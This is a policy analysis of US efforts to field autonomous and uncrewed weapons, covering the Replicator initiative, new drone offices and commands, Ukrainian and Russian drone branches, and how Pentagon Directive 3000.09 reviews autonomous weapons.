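The Air Force's attitude to uncrewed fighters has changed. In 2014 Scharre thought it telling that an instructor of Reaper crews, rather than a fighter pilot, had written an article proposing an uncrewed air-to-air fighter. The Air Force is now developing such aircraft and plans for one person to direct several of them. It had neglected that idea when the person would have sat in a trailer, and the idea became much easier to accept once the person in charge was a fighter pilot.

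So resistance has faded mainly where uncrewed aircraft support the pilot's position. The Air and Space Forces Association, an advocacy group for the Air Force, opposes a separate robotics command. A decision to buy fewer crewed fighters to pay for uncrewed ones, or to send uncrewed ones on important missions alone, would be better evidence of a deeper change. The Air Force could start sending them alone fairly quickly if the aircraft were good enough.

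The wingman role keeps uncrewed aircraft subordinate to pilots, but it may require more delegation to software than the Predator did. A Predator had a pilot and a sensor operator who could spend hours watching one house. A fighter pilot with four uncrewed wingmen has to fly her own aircraft, avoid missiles and track the enemy, so she may have only seconds for each drone. The drones will have to do most of their own flying and much of the searching, and she will be under pressure to accept the targets they identify.

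## The Replicator initiative and its successors

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched the Replicator initiative, which aimed to give the armed forces thousands of autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months. Its main purpose was to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that a commander could accept losing them. Replicator is a useful test of whether civilian leaders can use a programme and money to overrule the services, because the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian ran it herself.

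### How Replicator worked

A service normally spends years writing a requirement for a weapon, finding room for it in the budget and developing it. Replicator was supposed to skip most of this. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, did the daily work, looking for systems that companies had already built or nearly built. Hicks said at the outset that she was not creating a new bureaucracy, and the Pentagon raised part of the money by shifting funds from other programmes. The Washington Times (2024) put total funding for fiscal 2024 at about $500 million. If a purchase stalled over a contracting rule or a safety certificate, officials could take the problem to Hicks, who outranked everyone involved.

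This approach often sped up purchases that a service already wanted to make. In November 2024, Replicator helped the Army buy two models of small commercial drone, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, welcomed them in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), so Hicks had little need to overrule him.

The harder part would come later, when the services had to train operators and pay for repairs and replacements from their own budgets. Hicks said people first asked her "Can it work?" and then "Will it stick?", according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

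### What had arrived by August 2025

Replicator missed its target. Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, but the goal was "multiple thousands". The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, but "multiple thousands" must mean at least 2,000, so even 900 deliveries would have been less than half the goal.

Officials described the result more favourably. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until a few months before the deadline, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract (Maher 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands. Both statements are compatible with a shortfall, since a drone on contract may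 still be months from delivery.

Lack of money doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Replicator bought in quantity, costs roughly $100,000, so the $500 million for 2024 would have paid for about 5,000. The Pentagon also had to buy boats, other drones and software, but it could still have afforded thousands of units.

The numbers also don't show whether the systems were useful. The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the first batch met the needs of the command responsible for the Pacific, but DOD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is classified. Replicator's supporters say its more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys technology. They have an incentive to say this because the initiative missed its target, but the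 next administration did expand the effort.

### Why Replicator fell short

The most detailed public account of what went wrong is a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025). It mostly describes technical and industrial problems.

In exercises, the software Replicator was trying to buy often failed to identify targets or to coordinate groups of vehicles from different companies. This failure matters most for delegation, because software that finds targets and divides them among the drones would let a few people supervise the whole group. Nobody held back a system that was ready, so this was not a domestic brake.

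Some of the hardware was unreliable, and manufacturers delivered late. Industrial capacity depends partly on politics, because companies don't build large drone factories without large orders. The Air Force's early missile programme faced a similar Catch-22. If the Pentagon had ordered small drones in quantity ten years earlier, Hicks might have found more factories ready to make them. Earlier domestic choices may therefore have contributed to the delay, though it is hard to say how much.

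Officials also chose some systems badly for Replicator. A few were unfinished or still being designed when they were selected. BlackSea Technologies' small boats were poorly suited to long missions, a serious weakness in the Pacific, and the Switchblade performed poorly under electronic jamming. Hicks's deadline probably encouraged officials to pick whatever seemed available. If so, these mistakes resulted from pushing too fast.

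There is little direct evidence that the services resisted Replicator. The closest evidence concerns the Navy's robotics work as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed more than 200 officials and found that uncrewed projects tended to be neglected when crewed ships and aircraft took priority, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. The Navy agreed with the findings. Such neglect slows automation even if nobody is hostile to drones. This fits Thomas Ehrhard's explanation of the Air Force's record, that uncrewed aircraft lacked a group inside the service to fight for them.

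Congress also had doubts about Replicator, but the Pentagon still got its money, and the doubts did little to slow the initiative's first two years. The Congressional Research Service (2026) questioned whether members had enough information to oversee the initiative, and secrecy made oversight harder.

### Slow buying as a separate brake

Even if every officer had wanted Replicator's drones, the Pentagon's normal way of buying weapons would have delayed them. Suppose an officer sees a promising drone in Ukraine in spring 2026. Her service could try to include it in the fiscal 2028 budget, which the Pentagon prepares during 2026 and the president sends to Congress in early 2027. The money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. The service would then have to sign a contract and test the drone, by which time Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the design several times.

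Each step in buying a weapon has a purpose, but together the steps slow procurement. Congress votes the money so that the government can't spend without consent, testing protects soldiers from weapons that fail, and companies can challenge contracts so that officials don't simply reward their friends. The Navy had 47 separate robotics programmes before it set up an office in December 2025 to bring them together. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Shakes Up its Unmanned-Systems Office Once Again* reported that the shipbuilders Saildrone and Blue Water Autonomy sued the Navy in 2026 after it limited the competition for a medium-sized uncrewed ship to seven other firms.

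Acquisition rules are also a domestic brake, but unlike service culture they slow even the crewed aircraft and ships that officers favor. The Pentagon chose a company to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. A fighter can still be useful after 14 years, whereas a small drone may be out of date in one, so rules that treat both alike can hold back cheap drones much more. If service culture also played a part, crewed aircraft and ships would get through the same rules faster, and the GAO's findings suggest that this happens to some extent in the Navy.

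Civilian leaders can fairly easily weaken independent testing as a brake on automation. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Military Times, 2026) describes a GAO report which found that the office now oversees only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. Replicator had drones that could not find their targets, so less testing seems a risky way to save time.

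### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Group

The Trump administration first tried to let lower-ranking officers make buying decisions. In June 2025 the president signed the order "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". The next month Hegseth allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy small drones for their own units, and told the services to treat the smallest ones as consumable supplies, more like ammunition than aircraft. Units that can buy drones this way don't have to wait for a new weapons programme. But the orders were mainly meant to get more drones to the troops, who would still steer many of them by hand.

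The Pentagon then moved all of Replicator from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new organisation within US Special Operations Command. In a statement to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon called it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but articles also use other names, including "Autonomous Working Group" and "Autonomous Warfighting Group". Special Operations Command was attractive because it works with all the services and, unlike most combatant commands, has flexible powers to buy its own equipment, which let the administration bypass the services more than overrule them.

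The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026). It requested less, $52.8 billion, for the entire Marine Corps. But an organisation of this kind can't operate a fleet of that size alone. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" and said many of its programmes would be "executed with the services". A service could therefore still neglect a drone it disliked after the group had chosen it.

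### A portfolio manager above the services

In a memo of 29 June 2026, Hegseth created a stronger office for dealing with the services, led by a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg. The manager took charge of small and medium drones, most uncrewed boats, ground robots, defences against drones, and the AI that guides them. The Autonomous Warfare Group now comes under this office.

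The manager decides whether a weapon moves to its next stage of development. He can make the services shift money from one programme to another and can stop a system from reaching the forces. Every part of the Pentagon must also clear its plans for drones with his office before talking to Congress about them. Carl Builder expected the services to defend themselves by rallying their friends in Congress. This rule is meant to prevent that, but retired officers and manufacturers can still appeal to those friends.

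The services kept the largest programmes, including the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker. The official reason is that the law sets a separate approval process for major weapons, but the arrangement also leaves the services in control of the uncrewed aircraft most likely to take money or missions from crewed ones. If service culture is a strong brake on automation, it should matter most in these programmes, where the new manager can't overrule the services.

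It is still unclear how much the manager will use his powers. Hegseth gave the job to Owen West, who is also preparing the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that his office will stay small and leave most of the money and the buying to the military departments. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which West and his deputy wrote that their new way of buying "must strengthen the Services". They may have written this sincerely or to reassure people whose help they need.

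The services have complied so far, at least on paper. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered his service to build autonomous systems into its aviation, armoured and artillery units. The Navy had created its own robotics office in August, with almost the same name as the Pentagon's. The Navy replaced the head of its robotics programmes after only eight months and gave her work to the official who also oversees surface warship purchases. That could speed up decisions, or it could leave uncrewed vessels competing with crewed ones for that official's attention.

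### What Congress had granted by December 2026

Nearly all of the $54.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The administration put $53.6 billion for drones into a separate $350 billion reconciliation request, leaving about $1 billion in the regular budget.

Senior Republicans disliked this plan. In June Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate's defence spending panel, said another reconciliation bill for defence was "not an option", according to Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that weapons makers need steady annual funding and will not expand in response to one-time funding. It added that the Pentagon had committed only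 half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

| Stage | Amount for the Autonomous Warfare Group | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Received |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion | Nearly all of it tied to a reconciliation bill that Congress had not passed |
| House Appropriations Committee, June 2026 | $1 billion | Not law |
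| Senate Appropriations Committee, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion | Not law |

The committee figures come from two MeriTalk articles, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* and *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If the Senate's $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about 7 per cent of what the administration wanted, but still nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. The committees were willing to fund rapid growth in autonomous systems, but not at the scale or by the route the administration had chosen.

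None of that money was available by early December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law as of 30 November. A stopgap law, due to expire on 11 December, broadly continued the previous year's funding. If the group kept spending at its 2026 rate, it would have about $45 million for the ten weeks the law covered. President Trump urged the Senate in November to pass the reconciliation bill immediately. But Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's panel, said there was no time left, and his party was due to take control of both chambers in January.

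On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader took a first procedural step towards a package that would combine another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026) reported that the main military dispute was over the war with Iran. Democrats wanted to block money for further offensive operations. That dispute held up the drone money, so Congress acted as a brake on automation here whether or not its members objected to autonomous weapons.

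The administration had asked for the drone money on top of the services' own budgets, so the services had little reason to fight it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. That would take money from ships and aircraft the services want, giving them a reason to resist.

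## Separate branches and commands for uncrewed forces

A government that can't persuade pilots and ship captains to take uncrewed systems seriously can assign those systems to a separate branch or command. Ukraine created such a branch in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed permitting an American robotics command, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a more ambitious one.

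### What a new organisation changes

Suppose an air force can afford either ten more fighters or 2,000 drones. The staff who write its budget are mostly fighter pilots, so they will probably choose the fighters, and the defence minister may never learn that there was a choice. If a separate branch runs the drones, its commander can ask the minister for the money directly, and the minister, rather than the fighter pilots, has to decide between the two.

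The new branch also needs battalion commanders, staff officers and generals, and it will fill those posts with people who know drones. Rosen's theory implies that these posts matter more than the money, because able young officers go where they can rise. The same people will write the branch's doctrine, its manuals on how to fight. Infantry officers in the US Army treated the tank as a helper for soldiers on foot, and officers whose careers depended on tanks would probably have written a different doctrine.

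A separate organisation can also cut a technology off from the people who need it. In 1918 Britain merged the air arms of its army and navy into the RAF. For most of the next two decades the RAF controlled the aircraft on the Royal Navy's carriers but gave bombers much higher priority. The US Navy kept its own aviators, and by 1939 its carrier aircraft were well ahead of Britain's. Britain was also short of money, so divided control was probably only part of the reason.

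Officers in a new branch will have their own jobs to defend. Today's drone crews want more drones, but software that let one person direct fifty of them would threaten most of the crews' jobs. A drone branch could therefore speed up the purchase of uncrewed systems and later slow delegation to software, much as the US Air Force did with the Predator.

### Ukraine and Russia

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* (2026) puts the branch at 2.5 per cent of the armed forces' personnel and quotes a claim that it accounts for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets. If Ukraine has around 900,000 people in uniform, the branch would have about 22,000.

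UNN's *The Unmanned Systems Forces have demilitarized more than 100,000 occupiers* (2026) reports the branch's claim that it had killed or wounded more than 100,000 Russians since the start of the year. The branch also claims success at a job no infantry brigade would have taken on, attacking the "shadow fleet", the tankers Russia uses to get around sanctions. It says it hit 285 of these ships in the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov in ten weeks.

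Ordinary brigades kept most of the drone fighting nearer the front. According to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), the Defence Ministry credits drones from all Ukrainian units with killing or severely wounding 302,000 Russians by late October. In September, Ukrainian drones killed or disabled 32,739 Russian soldiers, or about 1,090 a day. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, reports that the branch hit 2,699 infantry in the first five days of October, 39.7 per cent more than in September, which implies about 390 a day in September. On these figures, the branch caused roughly 35 per cent of September's drone casualties and other units caused the rest.

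These figures are Ukraine's own wartime claims, and the two counts may not define a casualty in the same way. Ukraine does require a video of each hit to be uploaded to Delta, the military's digital battlefield system, and Brave1, a government technology organisation, checks the videos. But even accurate figures would not show that the branch made Ukraine's drones more effective. The other 97.5 per cent of the armed forces includes cooks, mechanics and infantry holding trenches, so a comparison per head overstates the branch's effectiveness. And if the branch took the best drone crews from the brigades, its results would improve and theirs would worsen, even if Ukraine hit no more targets overall.

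Ukraine also rewards units for using drones well without moving anybody to a new organisation. A combat unit earns points for each verified hit and can exchange them for drones, jammers and other equipment on an internal marketplace. This gives even a brigade commander with no interest in drones a reason to look after his drone crews. The points do not help him get promoted, and they may tempt crews to chase high-scoring targets over those that matter more to the battle. But unlike a separate branch, the scheme gives ordinary units control over part of the drone budget.

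Ukraine seems to have created its Unmanned Systems Forces mainly to manage a technology that its army was already using. By 2023, brigades were flying drones in large numbers, many of them paid for by donations, and no group of officers had managed to stop them. The new branch may still have bypassed the normal promotion system. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, was a grain trader before the full-scale invasion. He volunteered in 2022, built up a drone unit and was running the branch by June 2025. Wars often produce fast promotions, but an established air force seems very unlikely to give command to a former grain trader with three years of service.

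Russia created its own Unmanned Systems Forces in November 2025, according to *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (Terajima, 2026). In April 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited Ukrainian intelligence that the Russian branch had 101,000 people, and said Russia wanted 165,500 by the end of the year. An enemy's estimate may be unreliable, but if this one is roughly right, Russia can hardly have recruited and trained that many people in five months, so it too must have moved many existing drone crews into the new branch.

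Russia set up its drone branch more than a year after Ukraine did, as one would expect if rivalry drives change. The two branches are weak evidence of whether a new organisation can overcome determined opposition within the military, because the war had already convinced most officers that drones worked. They are also weak evidence about delegation to machines, since people still steer most of the drones. The United States would be a harder test, because its pilots, submariners and tank officers are well established and it isn't fighting for survival.

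### Why the Senate committee chose a command

Congressional officials said the Ukrainian and Russian branches had partly inspired the Senate committee's proposal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* (2026). They also cited Replicator, which had left open who would train drone units and deliver them to the combatant commands. The committee's debate, which one official described as "very long, very spirited and very useful", considered creating a new service, creating a new command and leaving the work where it was.

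In Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026), a member of the committee's staff explained the choice of a command over a separate service. Uncrewed systems are "not a new domain", the staff member said. They operate under water, on the surface and in the air, so a drone service would overlap with every existing one. The staff member expected the command to move quickly at first and to pass the job of raising uncrewed forces to the services "sometime in the future".

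The proposal is section 917 of the Senate's annual defence policy bill, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces. It says the president "may" establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, so he would not be required to. The commander would be responsible for training, doctrine and getting the services' machines to work together. Space systems, cyber weapons and the communications that control nuclear weapons would stay outside the command.

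Under section 917, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each have to set up a component of the command with its own robotics specialties, training and promotion tracks. Each service would report on these careers in the manpower figures that the Pentagon sends Congress every year, which would make it easier to catch a service that neglected them, or "shirked" in Feaver's terms.

But the services would still control careers. US Special Operations Command, which Congress created in 1987 because the services had neglected special operations troops, has a similar weakness. It has its own budget and has built a powerful force, but the services still promote its members. The Marine Corps had no special operations component until 2006. Section 917 would at least require all four services to take part from the start.

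Handing uncrewed forces back to the services could undo much of the benefit. If the command started in 2027 and handed them over ten years later, an officer who entered robotics at 22 in the first year would be only 32. Unless the separate promotion tracks survived, boards dominated by pilots, ship captains and tank officers would decide whether she became a general.

The idea has support in both parties. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, voted against the whole bill in committee but backed this part, stressing that it was "permissive, not mandatory". The bill then stalled for reasons largely unrelated to the robotics command. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* (2026) reports that a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, 50 to 46, as Democrats objected to military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own bill a week later.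 Only the Senate version includes the command, and Congress had not passed a final bill by early December.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

In April, Defense One reported, Hegseth wanted an autonomous warfare command inside an existing command, but by the end of September he wanted a full combatant command. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) quotes him as saying Ukraine had shown the need for a "purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt".

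He gave the preparation to a one-year effort called Project Agincourt, named after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger French army in armour. Owen West runs it, and his second-in-command is Max Strasiser, an enlisted Navy SEAL who had led development of uncrewed boats and aircraft for a special operations unit. It is unusual for an enlisted man to hold that position in planning a four-star headquarters, and the choice fits Hegseth's wish to give front-line users more say.

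The project is also trying out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), operators, engineers and companies will develop machines together in short cycles, and the Pentagon will decide which ones to buy in quantity based on how they perform in exercises or combat. A service that disliked a drone would find it harder to dispute good results from combat. But the people running the trials will want the new command to succeed, so they may judge its machines too generously.

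Vincent writes that the plan needs a new statute, but the National Law Review says the president can establish a command under existing law if he tells Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second reading seems better, because section 917 relies on the same power. The command would probably need new legislation to hold its own budget and buy its own equipment, as Special Operations Command does. A later secretary could take back any powers that Hegseth merely delegates.

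The November memo that Vincent obtained set one of its earliest deadlines for robotics careers, before a commander is chosen in January 2027 and the command starts that October. The Senate has to confirm the commander, and Democrats are due to control it by the January deadline. They could reject or delay the nominee even if the president set up the command without asking them.

The services have reasons both to cooperate with the joint command and to protect themselves. The Army's order of 1 October also called for an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, more robotics careers and a single official to buy autonomous systems, according to the National Law Review. The order is the quickest response from any service and may help the joint command by giving it a partner. It also gives the Army grounds to argue later that it is already handling the matter and doesn't need a joint headquarters.

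Hegseth says he wants a "high-low mix" of sophisticated weapons and large numbers of cheap drones. A separate command for the drones could make this harder, because a fighter wing that expects somebody else to bring them has little reason to buy them, train with them or change its tactics. The Ukrainian points system, by contrast, gives ordinary units an incentive to adopt drones themselves.

### The case against a robotics command

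The most prominent opponent of section 917 is the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), which has lobbied for American air power since 1946. AFA's *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) asked the committee's leaders to drop the section. The letter relies heavily on David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and dean of AFA's Mitchell Institute. He argues that armed forces should organise around objectives and campaigns rather than types of hardware. He writes that under a separate command, robots "risk being separated from the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight".

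An admiral in the Pacific might need drones to find enemy missile launchers an hour before his bombers arrive. If the drones answer to a headquarters in the United States, he has to request them, agree on targets and radio frequencies, and hope that nobody else has a more urgent need. If the drones come late and he loses the bombers, each headquarters can blame the other. Deptula expects enemies to exploit such gaps between commands.

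Section 917 partly addresses this. The robotics commander could not control operations in another command's area unless that area's commander handed over control or the defense secretary ordered it. He would also set up smaller robotics headquarters under each regional commander. In its letter, AFA objects to his responsibility for "operational employment through other combatant commands", but "through" suggests that the other commands would direct the fighting. The letter predates Hegseth's more ambitious plan, and the objection will be stronger if the Autonomous Warfare Command lacks these limits.

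AFA has a better argument about design, which is that the people who develop crewed aircraft should also develop the uncrewed ones, so that the two work together from the beginning. An uncrewed wingman has to share tactics, data links and often airfields with the fighter beside it. Britain's experience with naval aircraft between the wars supports this argument. But the letter describes uncrewed submarines as "vital tools" for crewed ones. A community that develops both will probably design the uncrewed version as a helper, and may never ask whether it could do the job alone.

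Some evidence points to self-interest. In the same letter, AFA thanks the senators for requiring at least 1,800 fighters, allowing multi-year purchases of the F-35 and F-15EX, and making pilots' careers more flexible. It also thanks them for requiring 180 MQ-9 Reapers, so it isn't simply hostile to drones. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* (2026) notes that weapons contractors help fund the Mitchell Institute. This funding could bias Deptula, but the direction is unclear because some contractors make both drones and crewed aircraft.

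People with no stake in pilots' careers have also criticised the proposal. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which generally favours a smaller American military role, expects many robots to become part of a soldier's personal equipment and wants them in the lowest levels of each service, with no central command. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities thinks the headquarters would duplicate existing work. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that it would act as a "sales team" for autonomous systems, and Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center predicts that entrenched interests would keep it open. If Logan and Grazier are right, the command would promote autonomous systems, as its supporters need it to, but would continue doing so after this was no longer necessary.

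Deptula's argument is therefore partly sound, but it also suits his service. The Air Force itself grew out of the belief that aircraft needed their own organisation. Army and Navy officers objected because they wanted aircraft to stay with the commanders they supported. The arrangement AFA prefers is close to the one the United States had when there was only one wing for drone pilots to command and the Navy replaced its planned strike drone with a tanker.

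The best arrangement probably depends on the machine. Uncrewed wingmen belong with the Air Force because they have to fight beside its fighters, while a new command could do more for cheap drones that no established community wants. Hegseth's drone office already divides them roughly this way. A large uncrewed bomber meant to fight alone would fit poorly in either organisation, because fighter pilots would have little use for it and a command that specialised in cheap drones might not want to pay for it.

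## Directive 3000.09: the Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks approved the latest public version in January 2023, seven months before she launched Replicator. The directive allows the Pentagon to build and use autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve some of them first. People often wrongly describe it as a ban, or as a rule that a person must approve every attack.

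### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense classifies a weapon by what a person still has to decide after activating it. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, but its software can find and rank possible targets, choose when to fire and steer the weapon to its target.

An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one that a person can watch and stop, but it fires if the person does nothing. An example would be a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to switch it off.

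The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" does not appear to loosen the definition.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not always clear, because an operator may also select a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones still count as semi-autonomous if they then hunt the tanks one by one.

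### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons in all three categories must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

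The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", a phrase that usually means a person who authorises each attack. This is because a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to send a drone, what it may attack and how long it may search.

The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off.

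Testing must be realistic and include trials against an enemy who adapts to the weapon. If engineers later change the software, they must check that they have not damaged its safety features. The directive calls for reducing the risk of hitting the wrong target to an acceptable level, and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

### One drone's route through the review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square, searches for one model of missile launcher and attacks any it finds. It will have no radio contact with its crew. The drone is an autonomous weapon because the crew chooses a type of target rather than a particular launcher.

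The Army can do research and early design without special permission. Before formal development begins, it must submit the drone for review by the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, that the drone will stay inside its square, and that the Army has considered the danger to anything that isn't a launcher, such as a farmer's truck. They also look at the drone's protection against hacking, the plans for testing it, and a preliminary legal review.

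If all three approve, the Army builds and tests the drone. The Army then needs a second set of approvals before sending it to combat units, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Tests must now show how reliable the drone is in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Its operators must have adequate training, and the Army must have a system for noticing when changes on the battlefield make the drone less safe.

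Two years later the Army might want to use the drone against fuel trucks as well, or use it in a city after testing it in a desert. If the change is substantial, the drone has to go through both reviews again.

Small changes to the drone's purpose can take it out of the process altogether:

| Version of the drone | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts any launcher of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
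| Does the same while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Attacks only launchers that an operator has picked on a screen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Shoots down drones swarming a staffed base while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Defends the same base but also fires at enemy soldiers | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Disables equipment without physical or lethal force | Autonomous | No |

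Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles are exempt because a person may not be able to approve each shot in time. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The exemption for bases applies only to attacks on equipment, so a base's defences lose it if they target people. The directive is therefore most lenient about delegation where competitive pressure is strongest and the danger to people is lowest.

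The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion may be the most important, because it probably covers targeting software like Maven when it isn't part of a weapon. If so, the Army could field a program that recommends 500 targets a day without any of the directive's reviews, even if officers had very little time to check each target.

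In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers.

### Whether the directive has restrained anything

Outsiders can't count the approvals, refusals or waivers under the directive, because the Pentagon doesn't discuss reviews of particular weapons. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department is "always evaluating potential systems" to see which reviews they need, but would not comment on any specific system. Congress should know more, because it receives yearly reports and notices of waivers.

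The directive might also discourage people from proposing autonomous weapons. A colonel in charge of the imagined launcher-hunting drone faces two rounds of review by some of the busiest people in the Pentagon. Neither review is required if she adds a screen for an operator to pick each target and removes the mode that lets the drone pick its own. The service also makes the first judgement about its weapon's category, although it can ask a working group for advice.

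Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous systems "by doctrine and policy alone". Anduril's Altius drones are one example. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their radio link, but operators still steered them until the final dive.

However, Just Security doesn't claim that anyone made these choices to escape review. The forces may not have trusted the software, or their commanders may have wanted to make the decision themselves. The Pentagon may hold better evidence, because the directive calls for a written record before development and again before fielding whenever a weapon is exempt from senior review. If those records showed that offices repeatedly removed an autonomous mode just before a review was due, that would be strong evidence that the directive had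 narrowed the use of autonomy.

Project Whiplash, a plan for armed jet skis that steer themselves, may give a clearer answer. If it eventually produces a fully autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have to approve it, waive the review or keep a person in charge of targets.

The directive also depends on other people to carry it out. It gives the Pentagon's independent testing office several duties, including approving test plans for the biggest programmes, but Hegseth has cut most of that office's staff. The directive ties the use of AI in weapons to the department's broader principles for "responsible AI". In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of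 the ten projects said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and those on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The survey was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and it is unclear how many would count as autonomous weapons. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. But three people cannot give much help to 300 projects, and a service that wanted to review a weapon carefully might struggle to find a qualified adviser.

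The reviewers' own opinions matter even more, because the rule could be a strong brake if they distrust autonomous weapons and a very weak one if they want more of them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and he wants the Pentagon to keep buying cheap ones. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, who can waive the review, also oversees the Pentagon's drone office.

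### Human Rights Watch and the officials' defence

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", judged the 2023 revision inadequate. It objects that the standard of "appropriate" judgment leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

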